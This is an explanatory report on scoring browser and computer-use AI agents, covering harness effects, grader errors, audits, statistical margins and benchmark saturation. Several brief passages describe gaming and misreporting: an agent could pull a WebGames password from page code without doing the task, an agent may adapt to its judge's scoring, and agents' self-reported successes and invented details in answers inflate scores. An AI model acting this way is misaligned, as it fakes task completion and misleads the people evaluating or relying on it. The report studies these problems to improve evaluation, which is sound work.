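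ARC Prize replied that its standard setup avoids company-specific features to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since tested OpenAI's models with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the "Provider Adapter" harness uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the September model, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize on the model's November successor in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

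| Model | Standard setup | Setup with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's test, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize's test) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (ARC Prize's test) | 70.3% | 100% |

The change of setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, to 100%. The 100% alone doesn't show how much lower the model scores on the standard harness, where it has to rely on its own notes. On that harness, it was less than 8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

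The results at different levels of reasoning effort help explain the gap. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98% and 100% across the same range. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory, and to have added very little when the memory was kept. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best score compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

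The model also affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's standard test, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 points higher with the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% directly with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. The difference between those two scores includes the effect of the adapter as well as the model.

### What a score belongs to

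A benchmark score reflects the harness and settings as well as the model. ARC Prize now treats its two harnesses as measuring different things, and its policy is to label each result. But its *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for the GPT-6 family in the same column without naming the harness.

Testers can compare models by holding the harness constant. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard does this on its *Browser-Use* page, which lists one harness with 14 models and settings. The comparison is fair within that harness, but the models may rank differently in another. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.16% on ARC Prize's table, well ahead of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, although on a different set of games. A shared harness also puts a model at a disadvantage if it discards something that model relies on more than others do.

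People choosing an agent for real work normally get a finished product whose maker has chosen the harness, so the most useful score is for that exact combination of model and harness. If the only published score is for the same model in another harness, a buyer can check whether the product can drag, upload files and read a canvas, and how much of a long task it remembers. A product that lacks one of these abilities will fail some tasks every time, even if its model has a perfect score in another harness.

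## How success is checked and how often the verdict is wrong

A score depends on the model, the harness and the grader, which is the method that decides whether a run succeeded. A grader can fail a successful run (a false failure) or pass a failed one (a false pass). False passes are more dangerous for someone delegating work, because they make an agent look more trustworthy than it is.

### Three kinds of grader

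| Grader | What it reads | What it outputs | Typical false failure | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion token | The agent's final answer | Pass or fail | The agent solves the challenge but miscopies the code | The agent obtains the code without solving the challenge |
| State check | Data inside the game, website or computer | Pass or fail, sometimes with partial progress | The agent gets an acceptable result that the program does not recognize | The checked data are right but something else is wrong |
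| Model judge | The request and a record of the run | Pass or fail, usually with reasons | The judge overlooks evidence of success | The judge accepts an unsupported claim |

**Completion tokens.** In WebGames, the agent must find a challenge's password and report it. Thomas and colleagues published a short scoring program that passes the run if the password appears anywhere in the final answer. The same answer always gets the same verdict, but an agent can finish a challenge and still fail, for example by misreading one character or running out of steps before it reports the password. An agent can also pass without identifying the right password. Prompt Defender asks the agent to find the real password on a page designed to deceive it, but an agent could pass by listing every candidate.

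WebGames has no server that checks the work, so the password (or whatever the page needs to produce it) is on the agent's machine from the start. An agent could in principle get the password from the code running in its browser without doing the task. Disguising the password makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

The risk was small in the first WebGames trial because none of the eight tools let the model run code, but some newer harnesses do. Müller reports in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that the biggest improvement to Browser Use's agent came from letting it write Python to read pages and extract data. Such an agent might find a password in a page's code without being told to cheat, since WebGames asks for the password and reading the code is an ordinary way to get information from a website.

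Vardanyan's result shows little sign that the agent took passwords from the code. An agent that did so would probably have "solved" Slider Symphony as easily as any other challenge, but Vardanyan's agent failed it. Testers who want more certainty can withhold code tools or read the record of each passing run. They can also have their own server check for evidence that the challenge is complete before releasing the password, but this would make the benchmark harder to host.

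**State checks.** To grade GameWorld from the games' own data, Ouyang and colleagues added code to each game that exposes internal values such as the score, level and lives left. They chose 233 of these values by hand, about seven per game. After every step, a program compares the relevant values with the target and calculates success and progress. If the target is 100 points and the agent raises its score from 0 to 60, its progress is 0.6.

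Reading the values directly avoids the errors software makes when it reads a score off the screen, but the verdict still depends on rules that people wrote. In GameWorld, an agent that loses all its lives starts again within the same step limit and keeps its best progress, so a success can include several lost games. This is reasonable for a game, but the equivalent on a shopping site would be placing several wrong orders before the right one.

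Other benchmarks check databases, saved files or the contents of a page. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses three checks from WebArena. The first compares the agent's written answer with a reference answer, the second compares the final web address with the expected one, and the third checks particular elements on the final page. The first check may require an exact match or only a certain phrase. A language model may also judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, so even a rule-based grader can include a model judge.

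A state check works best when a task has one correct result, such as a particular value in a form, but a model judge is sometimes more accurate. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used a model judge to grade its runs on REAL because the judge was more accurate than REAL's programmed check of data stored in the browser.

Testers cannot read a live website's database, so they often use a language model to grade the run. In the original WebVoyager study, GPT-4V's grades matched those given by people on 85.3% of runs, according to Steel.dev, which collects published scores for browsing agents.

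In April 2025, Xue and colleagues found that existing model judges, including WebVoyager's, agreed poorly with people on Online-Mind2Web. They named poor judging and easy tasks as causes of WebVoyager's inflated scores. Operator, which had scored 87% on WebVoyager, scored 61% when people graded it on Online-Mind2Web. Harder tasks explain part of that drop, since the search-only agent's success rate also fell, from 51% to 22%.

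Xue and colleagues also built a better judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. It lists the key points of the request, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded, using the request, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

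WebJudge evaluates runs without the agent's final answer. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, warns that including the answer leads to many false passes because it may contain invented details. But if the agent on the PS4 errand opened the right page and then mistakenly reported the one-year price, WebJudge could still pass the run, because the screenshots and actions would look correct.

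WebJudge's verdicts match human verdicts on about 85% of runs, but the resulting success rates differ by only 3.8 percentage points on average. The gap is this small because false passes and false failures partly cancel out. On 300 tasks, 85% agreement means about 45 disputed verdicts. If 28 are false failures and 17 are false passes, the two success rates differ by 11 tasks, or 3.7 points. The overall score may be nearly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone using the verdicts to learn which tasks an agent can do.

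The best judge also depends on the tasks. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 model judges and found that none was best on every benchmark. Some testers use the majority verdict of several judges, as *Surfer 2* (2025) did on WebArena with five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting evens out random variation, but five copies of one model are likely to share systematic errors.

### An audit of 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 93 came from four web benchmarks and 57 from OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed. The other 46 runs have labels from the two models only.

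Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, so the failure was not evidence about the agent. Another five runs had too little evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
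| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but the types of error fit how each one is graded. WebArena's answer matching rejected a run that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. OSWorld's checks missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench runs on the open web, where an agent looking for a restaurant hit a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. The audit found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, which checks success by looking up definite values in business records.

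The 15.3% figure depends on human and model judgement. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. These runs included all the hard cases, so the range exaggerates the uncertainty for the full set. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an outsider who has only a text log of a run will miss many of the mistakes.

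A second audit found a similar rate of grader errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 WebArena tasks in four setups. They overturned 9 to 14 verdicts per setup, about 8% to 11% of the failures. In many of these runs, GPT-5.5 had given a correct answer in the wrong format or with harmless extra text.

These errors can distort comparisons because they affect some setups more than others. In one pair of setups, the automatic grader passed 49 tasks with a 15-step limit but only 43 with a 25-step limit, which made the extra steps look harmful. After human review, the totals were 58 and 57.

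Both audits reviewed only runs graded as failures, so they do not measure how often graders pass runs that should fail. Because correcting false failures alone can only raise a score, the audits do not establish that published scores are too low overall.

### Why the other runs failed

The audit by Dong and colleagues left 122 genuine failures. They sorted these by the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

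| Type of failure | Runs | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8) |
| Planning | 43 (35.2%) | Repeating a failed plan (20), breaking the task's instructions (18) |
| Carrying out actions | 17 (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong control or position (9), misusing a tool (6) |
| Other or unclear | 14 (11.5%) | |

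The most common failure was repeating an action that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag such runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. They did not test the idea, and a slow-loading page could trigger false alarms.

Planning failures are hard to distinguish from checking failures. An agent may repeat an action because it cannot find an alternative, which is a planning failure, or because it has a workable plan but does not detect that the last click did nothing, which is a checking failure. The two models' labels agreed much less on these causes than on whether the original verdict was right. The low share of execution errors is a more reliable result, although it may not apply to WebGames, where many challenges test precise mouse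 control.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and the grader passes 600, for a score of 60%. At the audit's rates, about 43 of the 400 failures were really successes and about 19 were broken tasks. The audit gives no rate for false passes, so assume that 5% of the passes, or 30 runs, are wrong. The agent then has 600 − 30 + 43 = 613 real successes on 981 working tasks, or about 62%.

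If 15% of the passes are wrong instead, the agent has 553 real successes, or about 56%. The true score may be above or below the published one, depending on the share of passes that are wrong, which neither audit measured. The table repeats the calculation for other published scores.

| Published score | Corrected score if 5% of passes are wrong | Corrected score if 15% of passes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
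| 30% | 37% | 34% |
| 60% | 62% | 56% |
| 90% | 87% | 78% |

These are illustrations rather than estimates, because error rates differ between benchmarks and may change as agents improve. They still show why false passes matter more at high scores. An agent that scores 90% has few failures left to overturn and many passes that could be wrong. For today's best agents, an audit of passes would therefore be more useful than another audit of failures.

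One result gives a rough idea of how much unchecked claims of success can inflate a score. The developer Notte reported a success rate of 86.2% for its agent on a 30-task part of WebVoyager, based on the agent's own claims. A model judge put the rate at 79.0%. If the judge was right, at least one in twelve of the agent's claimed successes was a failure.

### Two leaders with different judges

Steel.dev's table for Online-Mind2Web lists Browser Use's agent first with 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 second with 93%. Steel.dev also warns that the two scores came from different judges and are not directly comparable.

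Browser Use built its own judge with Anthropic's software for making agents. Müller, the company's chief executive, argues that screenshot-based judges are outdated. An agent that collects thousands of items with code may never display them on the screen, so a screenshot-based judge treats its correct answer as made up. This objection is reasonable. Browser Use published its results and its judging instructions, which tell the judge to trust specific details only if the record shows that the agent reached the source. The instructions also count "not found" as a valid answer after a thorough search. That answer is sometimes correct, but the judge has to decide how thorough the search was.

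Browser Use improved the agent with an automated loop that relied on the judge's scores, so the agent may have adapted to how the judge scores as well as become better at the tasks. Müller says the company kept some tasks out of the loop and saw improvements on older datasets too. These checks guard against memorizing particular tasks, but if the same judge graded the held-out tasks, they would not reveal whether the agent had adapted to its scoring.

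OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the second score more precisely as 92.8% and says that the model used only screenshots. Müller, whose company competes with OpenAI on this benchmark, notes that OpenAI did not publish its judge or its results for each task. The two agents' scores differ by about 13 tasks out of 300, which is little more than WebJudge's average error, so the difference could come entirely from the judging.

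Steel.dev lists both human and WebJudge scores for four agents, and the differences show how much the choice of grader can affect results. The human scores come from Yutori, which makes Navigator, one of the four agents.

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

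WebJudge scored three of the agents 12 to 14 points lower than people did and Claude 4.5 about 4 points higher. Claude 4.5 therefore ranks last by the human scores but second by WebJudge's. The 12- to 14-point differences are much larger than the 3.8-point average that Xue and colleagues found, so a judge that has been accurate for some agents may be much less accurate for newer ones.

The OSU NLP Group keeps human and automatic scores in separate rankings. New entries need both, according to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. Careerflow has an interest in this rule because it sells the human reviews, but the results above support requiring both.

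### Missing tasks in WebVoyager

WebVoyager scores are hard to compare for another reason, which is that developers no longer run the same tasks. As the live sites change, some of the original 643 tasks become impossible, and each developer decides which ones to drop or rewrite. Steel.dev's notes show how much the choices differ:

- Kura removed 41 tasks and reported 87.0% on the remaining 602.
- Om Labs reported 99.19% for an agent that used Claude Fable 5, which is 610 successes on 615 tasks.
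- A run of the same harness with Claude Opus 4.8 used 47 edited prompts.
- Notte's score came from 30 tasks, each repeated eight times.

Skyvern, another developer, says that it removed eight tasks and made small changes to bring the rest up to date.

Removing tasks that nobody can complete is fair, and the effect on the score is bounded. If every missing task counted as a failure, Om Labs' agent would have 610 successes out of 643, or 94.9%, and Kura's would have about 81.5%. The main concern is that developers decide which tasks are impossible and benefit from removing them.

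An example from Online-Mind2Web shows how generously a task can be judged impossible. Browser Use describes two of its agent's nine failures as impossible for any browser agent. One is a chess puzzle, which it calls impossible because its agent can't interact with the board. People solve such puzzles in a browser every day, so this is a limit of the harness. Browser Use still counted both tasks as failures in its 97% score, and reports 97.7% without them.

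Rewriting a task has similar risks. A booking request with a past date needs a new date, but a developer who edits the wording can also make the request clearer or easier. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports an audit that found ambiguous tasks and differences in how testers ran them. It offers a version of the benchmark with common rules.

### Repairing WebArena

WebArena avoids this drift because its sites are fixed. Its main weakness was the grading, which ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified repairs while keeping the original setting. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which uses the new version, lists the main changes: reviewed tasks and reference answers, graders that always give the same verdict on the same run, and numbered versions of the data, which at least let two developers confirm that they used the same test.

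The new version checks written answers with one program and changes to a website with another. The second program inspects the requests that the browser sends to the site. If an agent publishes a forum post, for example, the program searches for the request that contains the post's text. This is more direct than searching the final page for signs that the post exists.

But the method assumes that the agent works through the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent called Baya that communicates with a site through the site's programming interface. Baya could create the requested forum post, but WebArena-Verified did not count this as a success because the browser had sent no request. The study therefore kept the revised tasks but used WebArena's older outcome checks for many of them. Its scores are not directly comparable with official WebArena-Verified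 results, even though the task wording is the same.

Fixed tasks can also go missing. *Web$hell* (2026) reports running only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was no longer available to download. The missing tasks could change the score by at most 2.8 percentage points.

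## What agents have scored and how to read the numbers

Even a correctly graded score can be misleading if it comes from few tasks. In the original WebGames, each challenge is worth about two percentage points, so a gap that looks large in a table may come from only a few challenges.

### The results of February 2025

The first trial included Proxy, Convergence Labs' own agent, as well as general-purpose models. Every agent's percentage corresponds to a whole number of challenges out of 51.

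| | Success rate | Challenges solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 43.1% | 22 | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 21 | 7.0 points |
| Claude computer use | 35.3% | 18 | 6.8 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.5% | 14 | 6.3 points |
| People | 95.7% | 48.8 on average | 0.6 points (as published) |

The figures are old, but people continue to quote them, and newer scores on small tests have the same statistical problems.

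Proxy came first, completing one more challenge than the runner-up. The company that built Proxy also wrote the test, so even a larger lead would have needed an outside check.

### What the margin of error covers

Thomas and colleagues reported GPT-4o's score as 41.2% ± 7.0. The second number is a standard error, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the testers drew a different set of 51 challenges from the same pool. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual estimate is

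SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)) = √(0.412 × 0.588 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.070

or 7.0 points. The conventional 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 27% to 55%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score is at the bottom edge of that range.

The formula uses only the score and the number of tasks. It contains nothing about what happens when the same agent repeats the same challenge. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why this matters by splitting the variation in a score into two parts:

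total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of tasks, because some are harder than others. Prediction variance comes from the model, which may give different answers to the same task.

Suppose one agent always solves the same 21 challenges and fails the other 30. It scores 41.2% on every run, and all of its variance is data variance. Another agent has a 41.2% chance of solving each challenge, so all of its variance is prediction variance, and its total would typically vary by three or four challenges from run to run. If both agents solved 21 challenges in a single run, both would get the same ± 7.0, although only the first agent is consistent.

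Repeated runs reduce only one part of the variance. Averaging ten runs would cut the second agent's standard error from 7.0 points to about 2.2, but it would not change the first agent's, because that agent's score depends entirely on which challenges are in the set. Wang notes that this data variance can be ignored when only those particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Nobody needs an agent to solve these 51 puzzles in particular, so the standard error for WebGames has to include data variance.

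The standard error also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the tester cares about, which the WebGames challenges are not. The ± 7.0 therefore does not measure how much easier or harder ordinary web tasks would be.

### Comparing two agents

GPT-4o solved three more challenges than Claude, a lead of 5.9 points. The simplest way to test such a lead is to combine the two standard errors:

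SE of the difference = √(7.0² + 6.8²) ≈ 9.7 points

The 5.9-point lead is smaller than its standard error. It would have to be about 19 points, or ten challenges, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and no two agents in the table are that far apart. The benchmark would need more than 500 challenges for a 5.9-point lead to be significant.

This calculation treats the scores as if the two agents had taken different tests. In Wang's analogy, a student who scores 60% on last year's exam may have had easier questions than a student who scores 50% on this year's. If both take the same exam, the ten-point difference is better evidence that one is stronger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired comparison, question by question, where practical. Models tend to do well on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the variation caused by the choice of questions.

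For each challenge, a tester records +1 if only GPT-4o solved it, −1 if only Claude did, and 0 if they had the same result. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), which covers the upkeep of a public collection of AI tests, gives the formula:

SE (paired) = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

GPT-4o's three-challenge lead over Claude is not reliable, however much the sets of challenges they solved overlap. The paired standard error depends on that overlap, which cannot be worked out from the total scores. If GPT-4o solved ten challenges that Claude failed and Claude solved seven that GPT-4o failed, the standard error is about 8.1 points, only slightly better than before. The overlap most favourable to GPT-4o is that it solved everything Claude did plus three more. The standard error then falls to 3.3 points, but the lead rests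 on only those three challenges. If the two agents were equally good, the same agent would still win all three one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way up.

Paired comparison can detect much smaller differences when testers also repeat the runs. Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. With one run per model and no pairing, a model at around 50% has to lead by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons with single runs is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On WebGames, this would put the threshold at around 14 points, or seven challenges, which makes GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, exactly seven challenges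 apart, a borderline case. However, the rule comes from language and programming tests and may not hold for browser tasks.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem near the top of their rankings. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* warns that leaderboards without standard errors can mislead because they present every difference as meaningful. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists the top three agents on WebArena at 74.3%, 71.6% and 71.2%. With 812 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the first two is about 2.2 points if results aren't paired by task, so the 2.7-point lead is too small to show that the first agent is better.

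### Who the people were

The human figure comes from 20 participants in the UK who said they had good web literacy. They spent about 80 minutes on the challenges, just over a minute and a half per challenge, and received £18.

The sample represents confident web users in one country, and the participants rated their own skill. The sample leaves out people who find websites difficult, some of whom might benefit most from a browsing agent. A broader sample would probably have scored lower, but how much lower is unclear because many of the challenges need only a click or a drag.

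The published margin of ± 0.6 is too narrow to describe this uncertainty. Twenty people attempting 51 challenges make 1,020 attempts, and the standard formula then gives

√(0.957 × 0.043 ÷ 1,020) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 points. This treats the attempts as 1,020 separate pieces of evidence, but they came from only 20 people and 51 challenges. Someone who struggles with one slider will probably struggle with the next, and a confusing challenge will trip up several people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error when results come in related groups like these.

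The human score of 95.7% means about 44 attempts failed. If nearly all of these failures came from two challenges that nobody could solve, the margin, calculated across challenges as for the agents, would be about 2.9 points. If they were spread evenly, it would be much smaller. The main result holds either way, because people were 52.6 points ahead of the best agent, about seven times the standard error of that difference.

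"Human performance" also means different things on different tests. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for game-playing agents, describes several of the studies behind such figures:

- ARC-AGI-3 used 486 members of the public, with ten people new to each game. The baseline for a level is the upper median number of actions among those who completed it.
- AI GameStore recruited 106 people online, with an average age of about 39. *VISTA* uses the median player's score as its reference.
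- GameWorld used two computer science graduate students.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 excludes people who failed the level, while failed attempts lower the human score on WebGames. An agent that reaches "human level" on ARC-AGI-3 has therefore matched the efficiency of a typical successful player, but on WebGames it would have matched the average success rate of 20 confident web users.

### Later scores

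Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, among others, on the 150-challenge version. The best system solved 48%. This is 4.9 points above Proxy's original score, but the difference is not evidence of progress because the challenges were different. The larger set gives a more precise score, with a standard error of about 4.1 points.

The paper again reports human performance of 95.7%, but this figure probably comes from the first study. At the pace of that study, 150 challenges would have taken each participant nearly four hours. Even if people found the new challenges exactly as easy, a new study of 20 people would match the old result to the nearest tenth of a point only about one time in twenty. If so, there is no proper human score to compare with the 48%.

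In the newest published result, Vardanyan's agent solved 45 of 53 challenges in November 2025. Vardanyan compares this with the same 95.7% human score, which has now been reported alongside sets of 51, 53 and 150 challenges.

WebGames appears to have no results for models released in 2026. Steel.dev tracks 14 benchmarks for agents and models, but not WebGames. Any WebGames score quoted today is for a model that is at least a year old.

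### When a test stops separating agents

A test can become less useful when agents get too good at it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Reaching the human score is not part of the definition, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

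Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the leaders are bunched with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index ranges from near 0, when the leading scores are well separated, to near 1, when they are almost indistinguishable. The standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. For the four agents in the WebGames table, with the fourth score in place of the fifth, R is about 0.63 and the index about 0.67. Akhtar and colleagues would class this as moderate, just short of high. The best of these agents still failed more than half of the challenges, so WebGames was poor at ranking them mainly because it had few tasks, not because any of them was close to solving it.

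When scores level off, it can be hard to tell whether agents have reached a benchmark's limit or just stopped improving, because the highest achievable score is often unknown. WebArena's top agents score close together, at 71% to 74%. People scored only 78.24% in the original study, and some of the benchmark's graders reject correct answers, so the practical limit for agents graded in the original way may be well below 100%.

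Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four benchmarks did this, too few to support a firm conclusion. The study covered only text-based benchmarks, so its saturation rates may not apply to browser tests that rely on screenshots.

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a clear recent case of saturation in a browser. The test has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, almost the same number as in the original WebGames. Agents saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. The index for these four is about 0.99.

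Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for most of the points these models lost. On the other 50 tasks, all four scored between 99.5% and 100%, so their ranking depends on those two puzzles. Artificial Analysis tried to make the test harder, for example by revising tasks until a model failed, but found no fair tasks that separated the leaders on browser use. An attempt cost $2.90 with Opus and $0.17 with Terra, which matters far more to a buyer than any difference in their scores.

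The grader checks each file item by item and gives partial credit, so the 98% is an average score rather than a success rate. It could mean that nearly every file was perfect or that many files had a small mistake.

The choice of measure also affects claims about WebVoyager. *Surfer 2* describes its agent as "effectively saturating the benchmark" because it solved every task at least once in ten attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 97.1%. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel usually wants it to work the first time, so the single-attempt rate is the relevant one.

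Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid measure of a task, saturation means the task can be considered solved. This applies only to the kind of task tested. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, takes a near-perfect score on the desktop test OSWorld to mean that an agent can do simple, realistic tasks in a Linux environment, which is much narrower than doing an office job.

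### Why the 2025 gap is out of date

In February 2025, people led the best agent on WebGames by 52.6 points. By November, the gap was about 11 points, if we take Vardanyan's result and the old human score at face value. The gap narrowed mainly because agents improved quickly, since human performance changes little from year to year.

A statement such as "agents fail more than half of the web tasks that people find easy" needs a date, the names of the models and a description of the harness. It is almost certainly wrong about agents in December 2026. But it is also unsafe to assume that the gap between agents and people has closed, because a high score on office tasks does not show that an agent can play Brick Buster.

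A new measurement would be inexpensive. At Kapoor and colleagues' average cost per run, one pass over the original 51 challenges would cost less than $100, and ten passes less than $1,000. Paying participants at the original rate to repeat the human study would cost £360. Publishing the result of each challenge as well as the total would allow paired comparisons between agents and show whether people and agents fail the same challenges.

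## Where agents fail: timing, pointing, reading and memory

An agent's total score does not show why it failed. Of the eight WebGames challenges that Vardanyan's agent failed, some required quick reactions and others exact placement. Browser games help separate these causes because testers can stop a game's clock or alter its controls and see whether the score changes.

### The arithmetic of delay

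An agent that needs L seconds to get from a screenshot to an action is acting on a screenshot that is L seconds old, and it can act at most once every L seconds. Vardanyan's agent took three to five seconds, so it could not avoid an obstacle that appeared one second before impact, however good its decision was.

Newer models are not necessarily faster. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 6.1 seconds per decision for GPT-6.1 Sol, a September 2026 model, even at low reasoning effort. In *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people playing games acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds.

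An agent can partly make up for this by queuing several actions at once, so that the harness keeps playing while the model thinks. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, calculate how far ahead the model must then plan. If thinking takes L seconds, the queue must already hold at least L seconds of actions when the model starts thinking, or the agent will stand idle. The new batch must also last at least L seconds, to cover the next round of thinking. The model therefore has to plan at least 2L seconds ahead, which is twelve seconds for a model that takes six seconds to think. In Flappy Bird, where the player taps to steer a falling bird through gaps between pipes, most of the pipes the bird would meet in that time are not yet on the screen.

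### ChatGPT Atlas in five games

In *Can Agent Conquer Web?*, Zhang, Li and Cui (2025) tested the agent in the October 2025 release of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. They told it to play until it got stuck and gave it no further help. It made ten attempts at each of four games.

| Game | Atlas, average | People, average |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, medium difficulty | 2 min 28 s, all correct | 10–12 min |
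| 2048 | 2,242 points | 3,463 points |
| T-Rex Runner | 45.5 points | 388.9 points |
| Flappy Bird | 0 pipes | 2.9 pipes |

In T-Rex Runner, where a dinosaur has to jump over obstacles, Atlas jumped too late and hit the first one in nine of ten attempts. Its scores hardly varied, as you would expect if the same delay caused every failure. It also looked for a setting to make the game start more slowly, but the page had none it could use. In Flappy Bird, it clicked more often from one attempt to the next without timing the clicks to the bird's fall, and it scored zero all ten times.

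Atlas's weakness in 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together, was planning. It worked out the controls, then repeated the sequence up, right, down, left ten times. It then ran the same kind of loop again without studying the board. Delay cannot explain the result, because the board changes only when the player moves.

The fifth game was Stein.world, an online role-playing game whose first task is to talk to a cleaning lady outside the starting room. Atlas spent more than 20 minutes trying to leave the room and then gave up. It had discovered that the keyboard moved its character, but it kept going back to the mouse. When Zhang and colleagues named the keys and the task in the instruction, Atlas got out within eight minutes and found the cleaning lady after about fifteen. It then failed to find a shirt for the next task.

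The human figures are rough. The Sudoku time comes from published averages, not from people solving the same puzzles, and the human scores in T-Rex Runner varied widely (a standard deviation of 326 points). The agent's failures in Flappy Bird and T-Rex Runner are too severe for this to matter, but the gap between the agent and human players in 2048 is less certain. The study covers an early version of one product, so it is better evidence about the kinds of failure than about how common they are now.

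### GameWorld with the clock stopped

When an agent crashes in a moving game, it may have chosen the wrong action or chosen the right one too late. GameWorld rules out the second by pausing the game while the model thinks. Its 34 games have five tasks each, and an agent gets 100 actions per task, most lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models in April 2026. Some used raw mouse and keyboard controls, some used named moves such as "jump" that the harness turned into key presses, and five used both, making 18 combinations of model and control method. The human scores came from two students, a novice who had never seen the games and an expert who had studied the rules and practised. Both had the same limit of 100 actions.

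| Success rate | Gemini 3 Flash (best agent) | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner games | 32.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Puzzles | 25.7% | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Platform games | 25.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
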